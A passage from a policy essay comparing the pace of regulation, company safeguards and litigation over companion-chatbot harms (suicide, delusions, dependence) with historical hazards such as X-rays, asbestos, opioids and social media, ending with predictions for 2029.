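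California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, is similar but more detailed. Companies must regularly remind children that the chatbot isn't human, but must tell adults only if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, and publish their procedure for handling suicidal users. An injured user can sue for damages. The lag to adoption was 31 months, and the law took effect in January 2026.

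The two laws also differ on which chatbots they cover. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California exempts only those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but that New York's might not. The difference matters because many of the reported deaths involved ChatGPT rather than an app built for companionship.

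New York's three-hour interval between reminders is a measurable standard, like the German radiologists' 2 millimetres of lead. But there is some reason to doubt that reminders do much good. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that people can become deeply attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine. They still favour reminders, because they are easy to provide and may help some users.

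From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will be useful, but an increase could mean more distress, more users or better detection, and it will not show how many suicidal users a chatbot missed.

Australia instead used a code drafted by industry groups, which the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered in September 2025, 30 months after the first documented injury. It took effect in March 2026. The code covers any system that could produce restricted material, such as instructions for violence or content about self-harm, whether or not it acts as a companion. A company must assess that risk in writing. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages and restrict access. If the risk is medium, it can either restrict access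 or make harmful replies less likely. Companies must also handle complaints, report every year and employ safety staff, and a breach can cost up to A$49.9 million. The code also applies to websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face.

Fraser and colleagues prefer this code to the American laws and to OpenAI's rules because the industry supplied expertise and the regulator can impose penalties. They disclose that one of the three has an honorary advisory role with the regulator. They also acknowledge that close cooperation can let an industry capture its regulator. Britain's asbestos rules of 1931 illustrate this risk, since inspectors negotiated them with manufacturers and rarely enforced them. The Australian code at least requires annual reports.

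### Audits in California and a list of banned features in New York

In September 2026 California adopted stricter rules for chatbots that children use. Developers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). They must repeat the assessment every year and publish it (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). The lag before these rules was 42 months.

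Audits are the first of these measures to regularly bring outsiders into the company to check its work. Their effect will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If each company can choose its own tests and pass mark, an audit may confirm only that the company did what it said it would.

New York followed on 28 October 2026, after 43 months, with a law that bans 12 kinds of feature in companion chatbots for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, that it has emotions or that it has a real relationship with the child. The law also prohibits flattery, sexually explicit messages, and messages that encourage secrecy or self-harm. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways of checking age, including one that doesn't need a government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. The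 attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and will run a website for complaints. Courts could order a company to shut a chatbot down. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the banned categories are broad and partly undefined. It is unclear, for instance, when ordinary encouragement becomes flattery. The British "dust datum" for asbestos was similarly imprecise. New York's list does at least target product design, whereas the state's 2025 law mostly required companies to add a reminder and a helpline number.

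Other states are also regulating chatbots. LaCasse counts 12 that had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced that year in 37 states. Most bills never become law, so the number of bills is a better measure of legislators' interest than of how well users are protected.

### Congress, Europe and China

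Congress had passed no comparable law by late October 2026, so the lag to a federal rule was at least 43 months. Some federal politicians have also tried to stop the states from acting. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state ones, except those on child safety. That exception may be one reason the states concentrated on children in 2026, though child safety was already popular with both parties.

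The European Union adopted a binding rule before New York did. Its AI Act of June 2024 requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act came 15 months after the first documented injury and four months after Setzer's death. But the European Commission had proposed the requirement in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before that first injury, so it can hardly have been a response to either death. The requirement was also not due to apply until August 2026. Fraser and colleagues note that the Act treated companion chatbots as low-risk, with disclosure as the main obligation.

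A European regulator also penalised a chatbot company early, using a law written for another purpose. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million in May 2025. The authority had raised concerns in February 2023, a month before the Belgian death became public. It found that the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data, gave them unclear privacy notices and did not check their ages, none of which required proof that Replika had injured anyone.

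Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023 mainly to regulate search engines and platforms where people share material with one another, so it fitted private conversations with a chatbot poorly. According to Fraser and colleagues, the government first wanted a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with a set of fairly specific rules.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published more interventionist draft rules on human-like AI. They called for a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They covered adults as well as children. Because the rules were only a draft, they do not mark the end of a lag between early injuries and a protective norm.

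### Many lawsuits but no verdict

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Setzer's death, to go ahead. Character.AI's developer had argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept this so early in the case, and let the family pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The ruling encouraged other plaintiffs, but it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

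No jury will decide that now, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled the case in January 2026, along with other families' suits. The dial painters' case ended the same way in 1928, with money for the women and no ruling on who was to blame.

Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy protection, on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company blamed high development costs. The company had also shut out its younger users, which may have reduced its income. These explanations are compatible, and nothing published so far shows how much the lawsuits, the development costs or the loss of younger users each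 contributed.

The app will probably survive. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for it with a bid that covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million, including non-cash consideration, and says the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. State regulators objected, and the court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unsettled claim has to compete with its other creditors.

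States have been slower to sue than families. In January 2026, 34 months after the first documented injury, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in June. The Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company on 14 October.

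As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and designing ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent. Deception should be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state may not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular suicide. The Federal Trade Commission also pursued William Bailey over false claims about his radium water, but its victory stopped only those claims.

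OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the teen version launched in August. The states reply that the new version may be no safer, and the failed parental alerts partly support this.

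Private plaintiffs are trying to prove the harder claim, that ChatGPT injured specific people. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen cases against OpenAI in California before adding four more on 14 October. A court in San Francisco is handling many of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The new plaintiffs include Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Tech Justice Law says both developed psychosis over several months of talking to ChatGPT and are now recovering. If either case reaches trial, the court will have to decide whether the chatbot caused the illness, made it worse or merely featured in it.

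As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The state suits mostly rely on older laws against deceiving consumers or misusing their data, so they don't test the new chatbot laws.

### Was the response unusually rapid?

Fraser and colleagues call the regulatory response to companion chatbots "unusually rapid". They point out that Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, after years in which governments had mostly regulated AI in general terms. These dates show that the rules came close together, but not how long people waited for them, so the table gives the wait from both starting dates.

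| Norm | Kind | Adopted | Months from March 2023 | Months from February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure requirement | Binding rule | June 2024 | 15 | 4 |
| New York's first companion law | Binding rule | May 2025 | 26 | 15 |
| Italian fine over Replika | Enforcement of data protection law | May 2025 | 26 | 15 |
| Australian code | Binding rule | September 2025 | 30 | 19 |
| California's SB 243 | Binding rule | October 2025 | 31 | 20 |
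| OpenAI's distress safeguards | Company rule | October 2025 | 31 | 20 |
| Character.AI's ban on minors' open-ended chats | Company rule | November 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| California's assessments and audits | Binding rule | September 2026 | 42 | 31 |
| New York's banned features for minors | Binding rule | October 2026 | 43 | 32 |
| Agreed pass mark for safe replies | Measurable standard | None known | At least 45 | At least 34 |
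| Court ruling that a chatbot company is liable for an injury | Enforcement | None known | At least 45 | At least 34 |

The claim holds up fairly well for a first binding rule. New York took just over two years to adopt one for chatbots, while Britain took 33 years from the first warning about asbestos and 65 from the first X-ray injury. American workplace regulators have needed nearly eight years on average just to write a standard. The chatbot rule still came more slowly than the responses to Elixir Sulfanilamide, which led to a new law in under nine months, and to thalidomide, on which Congress acted about 11 months after Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer about birth defects.

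The order of events was also unusual, because legislators acted before the industry had settled on good practice. With X-rays, doctors advised one another and professional societies adopted rules decades before most governments passed laws. New York passed its chatbot law several months before OpenAI introduced its main safeguards, although companies already had some weaker protections.

The comparison favours chatbots partly because Fraser and colleagues chose governments that had already regulated. They acknowledge that their sample is small and limited to wealthy countries. For the 38 American states without a chatbot safety law in July 2026, the lag was at least 40 months and still growing.

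Progress has been much slower on measurement. Radiologists needed a unit before they could limit a dose, and regulators have no equivalent for a conversation. New York can specify how often a reminder must appear, but none of these rules seems to set a limit on dangerous replies or specify a length for test conversations. OpenAI publishes scores for its own models on tests it designed. DelusionEval and similar tests might eventually become a shared measure, but somebody would first have to show that a better score means fewer injuries.

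The rules protect adults the least. The first documented injury was the death of an adult man, yet the strictest American rules, from September and October 2026, protect only children. Restrictions are easier to justify for teenagers, who are more impressionable and whom governments already keep away from alcohol and gambling. Many adults want a chatbot that acts like a friend and would resent losing it. An adult in New York is entitled to a reminder every three hours and a referral to a crisis service if the chatbot detects suicidal thoughts. Neither New York's 2025 law nor SB 243 requires a chatbot to stop agreeing with an adult's delusions.

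For that injury, adults depend mainly on company rules such as OpenAI's. In December 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General demanded that developers adopt policies against replies that encourage delusions, though this was only a warning. Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care, under which companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to any user. The duty would cover adults, as well as harms that build up over months even if no single reply breaks a rule. Companies would object that they couldn't know in advance what it required, and Britain's experience suggests that legislators might then replace it with a list of specific rules.

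## What the earlier cases predict for chatbots

New York passed its first chatbot law 26 months after the first documented injury, so the older cases can no longer predict how soon a first rule would come. They can still help estimate how long later stages will take, such as a measurable standard, enforcement or real protection for adults. The lag will probably differ between harms, as it did between the diseases that asbestos causes. In the older cases, protection tended to come sooner when the injury was distinctive and a regulator had real power. Companies that controlled the evidence sometimes delayed protection.

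### Self-harm, delusions and slow effects

The lag between early injuries and protective norms should be shortest for suicide and self-harm. A death can be dated, the conversation often survives, and newspapers report the case, much as they reported the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. But the elixir's victims all died in the same unusual way, whereas suicide has many causes. American regulators also have no general power to keep a chatbot off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. So far, rules about crisis helplines have come quickly and progress on what chatbots tell people has been slower, which fits the older cases.

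A measurable standard for those replies looks feasible. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a commission of the Virginia legislature, describes a test in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis with 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22% of the time. A regulator could set a pass mark on a test like this. Blame is likely to cause delay, as it may have with drug overdoses, because a chatbot company can argue that a user ignored its warnings or got around its safeguards.

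Protection against delusions will probably take longer. A delusion about a chatbot is distinctive, but psychosis is fairly common, and many of the recorded patients were already ill or had taken drugs. In this respect AI psychosis resembles asbestos workers' lung cancer, which Britain took much longer to compensate than mesothelioma. Many patients are also adults, whom the newest American laws don't cover. Protection could come sooner if doctors identified a pattern of symptoms that rarely occurs without heavy chatbot use, or showed that patients usually recover when they stop.

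The older cases suggest that protective norms will take longest to form around dependence and stunted social development, because loneliness and poor social skills are common, have many causes and develop over years. Lead in petrol is the closest comparison, because researchers could detect its effect on children's intelligence only by comparing groups. The evidence on chatbots comes mostly from small or short studies. JCOTS describes one that followed people for six months and found that they often drifted from using a chatbot for tasks into more intimate conversations. In an experiment with 3,000 people, uncritical agreement from a chatbot made later conversations with humans feel like more effort. A third study analysed 318 posts by self-described teenagers in a Reddit forum about Character.AI, who reported lost sleep, falling grades and withdrawal symptoms. Because they chose to post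 there, their accounts can't show how common such problems are.

New York is an exception to this pattern because it has already banned features that encourage dependence in children, before anybody has shown that they stunt social development. Teenagers' deaths and the experience of social media probably explain the early ban, since legislators already writing rules about self-harm could easily add rules about attachment. An early rule may not protect people, and it may take decades to find out, as it did with Britain's asbestos rules of 1931. A child who began talking to chatbots at eight in 2023 will be only 14 or 15 at the end of 2029, too young for anyone to know how the habit will affect their adult relationships.

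### Social media as the closest precedent

Social media is the best precedent for the slow harms because it shares some companies, and many users and alleged injuries, with chatbots. There is no agreed first documented injury from social media, so the table measures lags from academic warnings about addiction among adolescents. *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides*, a 2026 Bloomberg Law article by the litigator Hayden Miller, dates those warnings to 2016.

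| Event | Year | Years from the 2016 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers report what Meta knew about harm to teenagers | 2021 | 5 |
| American states begin passing laws aimed at social media (binding rule) | About 2023 | 7 |
| Australia bans accounts for under-16s (binding rule) | 2024 | 8 |
| First jury verdict for an injured user (enforcement) | 2026 | 10 |
| Meta agrees to time limits and audits (settlement with 47 states) | 2026 | 10 |
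| US federal law aimed at social media (binding rule) | None by August 2026 | At least 10 |

A more visible harm on the same platforms brought a faster response. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father publicly blamed Instagram in January 2019, and Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm the next month. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, less than five years after he spoke out. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the prediction that rules on self-harm will come before rules on effects that develop slowly.

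Scientists disagree about whether social media damages teenagers' mental health in general. JCOTS cites a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and key studies, which found a small negative association and a lot of weak research. The review's author and colleagues still advised the British government that extreme harm to some children justified action. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, calls the evidence of harm "vast" but concedes that scientists continue to debate it. JCOTS's word, "unsettled", better describes the effect on teenagers as a whole.

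Juries have ruled on harm from social media before scientists agreed about it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. The jurors could examine one person's history in detail, whereas researchers have to work out how social media affects teenagers on average. A jury could decide a chatbot case in the same way, long before researchers know the overall risk.

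Other cases concerned what companies had told the public. That same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. In September, a Texas judge ruled that TikTok had intentionally misled the public about its safety standards (Stan, 2026, *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*). Social media companies also settled a test case about the costs to schools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. More than 1,400 school districts have sued.

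Meta's settlement in August was much larger. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years, cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop notifications during school hours and let an independent auditor check the results. The annual payments come to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the design changes may matter more than the money. Meta will release about 30% of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay the same amount between them. The Berne Convention on white phosphorus matches addressed a similar fear of competition.

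Age limits are the most direct rule so far, but they are hard to enforce. Australia's took effect in December 2025. According to CBS News, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in Los Angeles that many people lie about their age to use Instagram, which already excludes under-13s. JCOTS says that age is a poor guide to maturity, and that checking it means collecting more data about children.

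Meta and Snap faced another jury in late October over alleged harm to teenagers, according to Euronews' *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms* (2026).

### What legislators learned from social media

JCOTS drew three lessons for chatbots: companies' voluntary promises had mostly failed, science alone could not produce solutions in time, and a lack of public data had delayed action. It advised Virginia to regulate design features rather than content, protect adults as well as children from extreme harm, and make companies disclose more. One of the two bills it studied would require large chatbot companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or severe injury they knew was linked to their product.

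The lesson about data is well supported, since lawsuits and whistleblowers revealed much of what the public knows about the companies' own research. How often voluntary promises fail is harder to measure, because news reports usually cover only the safeguards that fail.

Congress has been slower than the states. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate in July 2024 but not the House. Branch recounts in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* that technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed it as a threat to free speech that could cut vulnerable teenagers off from online communities. After the Los Angeles verdict, a campaigner quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* predicted a breakthrough, saying that "Congress always acts slowly until they act extremely quickly", but five months later Congress had still passed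 no such law.

### Tobacco, opioids, drugs or toxic chemicals?

The AI policy essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* points out that people who compare chatbots to an older hazard are usually also taking a position on who should regulate them.

Branch, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, compares companion chatbots to tobacco, alcohol and gambling, which governments keep from minors. This comparison suggests an age limit, with legislatures in the main role. Journalists often refer instead to the tobacco lawsuits. Fortune (2026) asks whether the social media trials are the industry's "tobacco or opioid moment", which treats the courts as the regulator. Branch also mentions oil shipping, where a 1990 law made companies carry insurance and pay heavily for spills.

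Miller compares AI with opioids. American opioid prescribing peaked in 2012 at about 81 prescriptions per 100 people, when doctors still took most of the blame. In 2017 a federal court consolidated 64 lawsuits against the industry. States, towns and others have since brought more than 3,000, often as public nuisance claims, which avoid some of the proof that product liability claims require. Several companies went bankrupt. Miller warns AI companies that their legal defences may prove just as weak. The comparison is less encouraging for users, because the courts took about 20 years to respond after doctors came to widely accept opioids for pain in the late 1990s.

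Bernstein would treat companion chatbots like drugs and medical devices. Companies would have to show that a new chatbot was safe before launch, and an agency, perhaps the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, could recall those already in use. Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors amount to recalls, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. Calling them recalls makes the bans sound milder, but teenagers would still lose access until someone could show that the new version was safe. Companies would have to prove, among other things, that a chatbot does not displace human relationships, and there is no accepted test for that.

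Thalidomide's history supports demanding proof of safety before launch, but the opioid crisis is evidence against relying on such proof, because the FDA had approved those drugs. An agency can establish that a product is reasonably safe when used as directed and still underestimate the effects of heavy use over years. Bernstein's proposal partly allows for this by requiring companies to keep reporting harm after launch.

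The forever chemicals essay compares AI to PFAS, whose makers knew about harm to laboratory animals long before the public did. Small exposures may injure some people without anyone being able to identify them, so the essay's model for regulation is an environmental agency that estimates risk across a population. The essay recommends separating the scientific estimate of a risk from the political decision about how much to accept, as a 1983 report by the US National Research Council did. It warns that whoever chooses the assumptions can decide the result. In 2025, for example, President Trump ordered nuclear regulators to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, although no new health data prompted the order. Robert Kehoe's "safe" threshold for lead had a similar effect for decades.

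The drug comparison is more useful for self-harm, because a regulator can test a chatbot's replies before launch. The chemical comparison suits slow effects better, although chatbot use has no exact equivalent of a dose. Hours of use come closest, but an hour of homework help is a very different exposure from an hour of simulated romance.

### Objections to using the older cases

Unlike an asbestos fibre, a chatbot can change every month. JCOTS notes that findings about a chatbot in 2022 may not hold for the same chatbot in 2024. This makes slow effects hard to study, because the version examined may no longer exist when the study ends. X-ray tubes also kept changing, so radiologists limited the dose that reached a person, whatever tube it came from. Regulators could similarly test a chatbot's replies regardless of version. Rapid change also makes repairs easier. Carmakers already fix some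 defects by sending new software to vehicles, and Bernstein suggests doing the same for chatbots. But an update can also remove a safeguard, so a single test before launch would not be enough.

Unlike older hazards, chatbots also leave a written record, which should make it faster to investigate a particular death. The record is less help in estimating the overall risk, because companies hold the records of the many users who stayed well. Bernstein answers the complaint that reporting would be a burden by pointing out that companies already collect this information for their own purposes. That argument is persuasive for counts of serious incidents, but sharing whole conversations is harder to justify, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a government or a researcher to read.

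Speech law is a stronger objection, at least in the United States, and the makers of radium paint had no equivalent defence. Section 230, an American law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. In the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyers avoided it by concentrating on design features such as autoplay. Section 230 seems to fit chatbots less well, since the company's own product writes the replies. The constitutional protection of speech is a harder problem. Bernstein argues that flattery and a human-like manner are functions of a product rather than expression, so the government can regulate them. This argument works for notifications and daily login rewards but is less convincing for flattery, which consists of words. Bernstein also cites the Florida ruling in the Setzer case, but that ruling was only preliminary, and courts could still strike down some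 of the new laws.

The benefits of chatbots could also delay protective norms. JCOTS cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, anxiety or depression, though most of the studies were small and lasted only days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained for mental health care, symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. Many more people use chatbots for work, study and practical advice. These benefits are a good argument against a general ban but a weak one against safety tests. Doctors, for example, kept using X-rays after they put lead around the tube.

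### Past panics over comics and railways

Many people have feared new media that turned out to be harmless, or much less harmful than critics thought. In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book blaming comics for juvenile delinquency, based largely on his observations of children he had seen in clinics. Publishers adopted a strict code within months, and it lasted in some form until 2011. After Wertham's papers became available to researchers in 2010, the scholar Carol Tilley found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

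This should worry anyone who relies on early reports about chatbots, which also describe troubled people whose doctors or families suspect a new medium. But other people can often check the chatbot conversations, whereas Wertham's notes were closed to researchers for more than 50 years. A surviving conversation can prove that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, but not that chatbots make teenagers lonelier, so a false alarm seems much more likely for slow effects such as loneliness than for self-harm.

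Some Victorians wrongly thought that the speed of trains would itself damage passengers' health, but the danger of collisions was real. In June 1889 runaway carriages at Armagh in Ireland killed about 80 people, and by the end of August Parliament had given the government power to require better brakes and signals. Critics of chatbots could likewise be right about one danger and wrong about another, so it makes sense to judge each separately.

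Nobody knows how often such warnings prove false, so the harm a mistake would do is some guide to how cautious to be. If fears about dependence prove unfounded, a rule that stops chatbots from claiming to have feelings when they talk to children will have done little harm, while excluding every teenager from chatbots would have done much more.

### Six predictions for the end of 2029

The predictions below, all for 31 December 2029, are inferred from a small sample of histories, most of them famous and none chosen at random. The prediction about liability is among the least certain, because companies can avoid a verdict by settling, as US Radium and Character.AI did. Failure of the predictions about delusions or social development would most weaken the explanations given here, because both predictions depend on the idea that distinctive injuries bring faster protection.

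| Prediction | Reason from earlier cases | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A court has held a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide or self-harm, even if an appeal is pending | The first social media verdict came about four years after a court began handling the federal suits together | No such ruling, even if the reason is that companies settled every case |
| More American states have binding rules on self-harm than on delusions in adults | Distinctive, visible injuries usually brought protection sooner | As many states, or more, have rules on delusions in adults |
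| No government has a binding numerical pass mark for chatbots' replies | Measurable standards for X-rays, radium and asbestos took at least 17 years | A rule in force that names a test and a minimum score |
| No national science academy or public health agency has concluded that chatbots cause lasting damage to children's social development | Slow harms with many causes took decades to establish | A published conclusion that they do |
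| A federal appeals court has blocked at least part of a state chatbot law | Courts blocked or overturned several American workplace rules, and speech law gives companies another argument | No appeals court has blocked any part of one |
| A lawsuit, leak or whistleblower has revealed a chatbot company's unpublished research on harm to its users | This happened with asbestos, tobacco and social media | No such research has become public in this way |
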